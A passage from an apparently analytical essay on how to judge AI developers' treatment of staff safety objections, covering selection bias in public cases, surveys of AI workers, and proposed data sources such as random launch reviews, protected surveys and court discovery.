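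The same sorting probably happens at AI developers. Companies will usually publicize internal objections that ended well, while former employees will usually publicize those that didn't. The rates in the database transfer poorly to AI developers, since most of the workers it covers, such as drivers and teachers, hadn't built the systems that harmed them. An AI researcher with rare skills has more bargaining power than a delivery driver, but also knows more company secrets and could be accused of leaking them.

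### Surveys of AI staff

A survey can reach people who never went to a reporter, but the recent ones are weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the best-known figure, from a survey by Movchan Agency: 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

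The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy," so it counted a worker who doubted a sales claim along with one who feared a dangerous model. It also counted anyone who had ever stayed silent, even if they spoke up every other time. "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of the leading developers. The result makes it plausible that fear suppresses some safety objections, but the 82% figure does not measure the share of safety staff who keep quiet.

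Another survey had a clearer population but a less relevant question. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from Oslo that surveyed 421 software developers in 2024. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. But feeling regret is different from raising an objection, and most of them said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position.

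AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey much closer to what is needed. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about details only insiders would know and checks for contradictory answers.

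The people who answer will still be volunteers, and someone with a grievance may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on an advocacy group's questionnaire. Someone who is very frightened may not trust any promise of anonymity. AIWI also says it won't compare companies, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's reputation comes from its conduct or its leaks. The questionnaire doesn't cover any Chinese developers.

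### Why selection does not excuse a documented case

Critics of the companies can fairly reply that even if the public record is unrepresentative, each case in it should still be judged on its own. If OpenAI ignored a warning about monitoring, heeding others wouldn't make that decision any better.

The critics are right about blame and partly right about risk. If the 60 accommodations in the invented example were all minor fixes and the 30 overrides included every warning about a catastrophe, the 60% accommodation rate would not be reassuring. A single removal can also have effects far beyond its share of the total if it leads hundreds of colleagues to keep quiet.

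But the reply doesn't justify calling a few cases a pattern. That requires either a count of similar decisions or evidence of a common cause, such as a policy that applied to everyone. OpenAI's exit contracts are evidence of a common cause, because the company used the same terms for departing employees in general. Separate dismissals are such evidence only if the same managers or the same rule led to them.

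Selection also makes individual dismissals harder to judge. The natural comparison is with employees who broke the same rule but never objected. Their cases almost never become public, because an employee who gets a private warning for sharing a document has no reason to publicize it.

### Data that would settle more

The most useful figures would be counts of staff concerns and their outcomes. *Call on AI companies*, an AIWI campaign, found in 2025 that no major AI company published such outcome data, as many companies in other industries do. Welch told Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* that internal reports would ideally be public, but doubted this would ever happen. Totals would be easier to release than the reports. The largest developers should already have some of these totals, since California's SB 53 requires them to brief their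 directors regularly about anonymous reports.

Counts from formal channels would still miss most cases in which leaders quietly accommodated a concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report good-faith safety concerns that "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration." The rule is sensible, but a concern that a manager accepts on the spot never enters the system. The published total would therefore consist largely of the harder disputes and make leaders look less responsive than they are.

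One way around this is to sample launches instead of complaints. An independent reviewer could pick 20 releases at random, read the test reports and messages about each, and ask the people involved what they had objected to and what their managers did. Random selection would turn up both objections that managers accommodated and objections they overrode. To catch retaliation, the reviewer could check a year later whether the objectors still had their jobs and authority.

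A protected survey could cover more people. If an outside body drew 100 names at random from everyone who had raised a concern, and all of them answered, it could estimate an accommodation rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The list would have to include former employees, since a survey of current staff would miss everyone who had been dismissed. The companies would also have to release them from any contract terms that might stop them from answering.

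Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can expose material that a company would never volunteer. Messages in New Mexico's case against Meta showed Mark Zuckerberg apparently siding with child safety staff on one question and overruling them on another. The public probably wouldn't have heard of either decision without the lawsuit. But lawyers ask for documents that bear on their claims and quote the most damaging ones, so discovery is better for establishing what happened in a particular dispute than for finding a representative sample of disputes.
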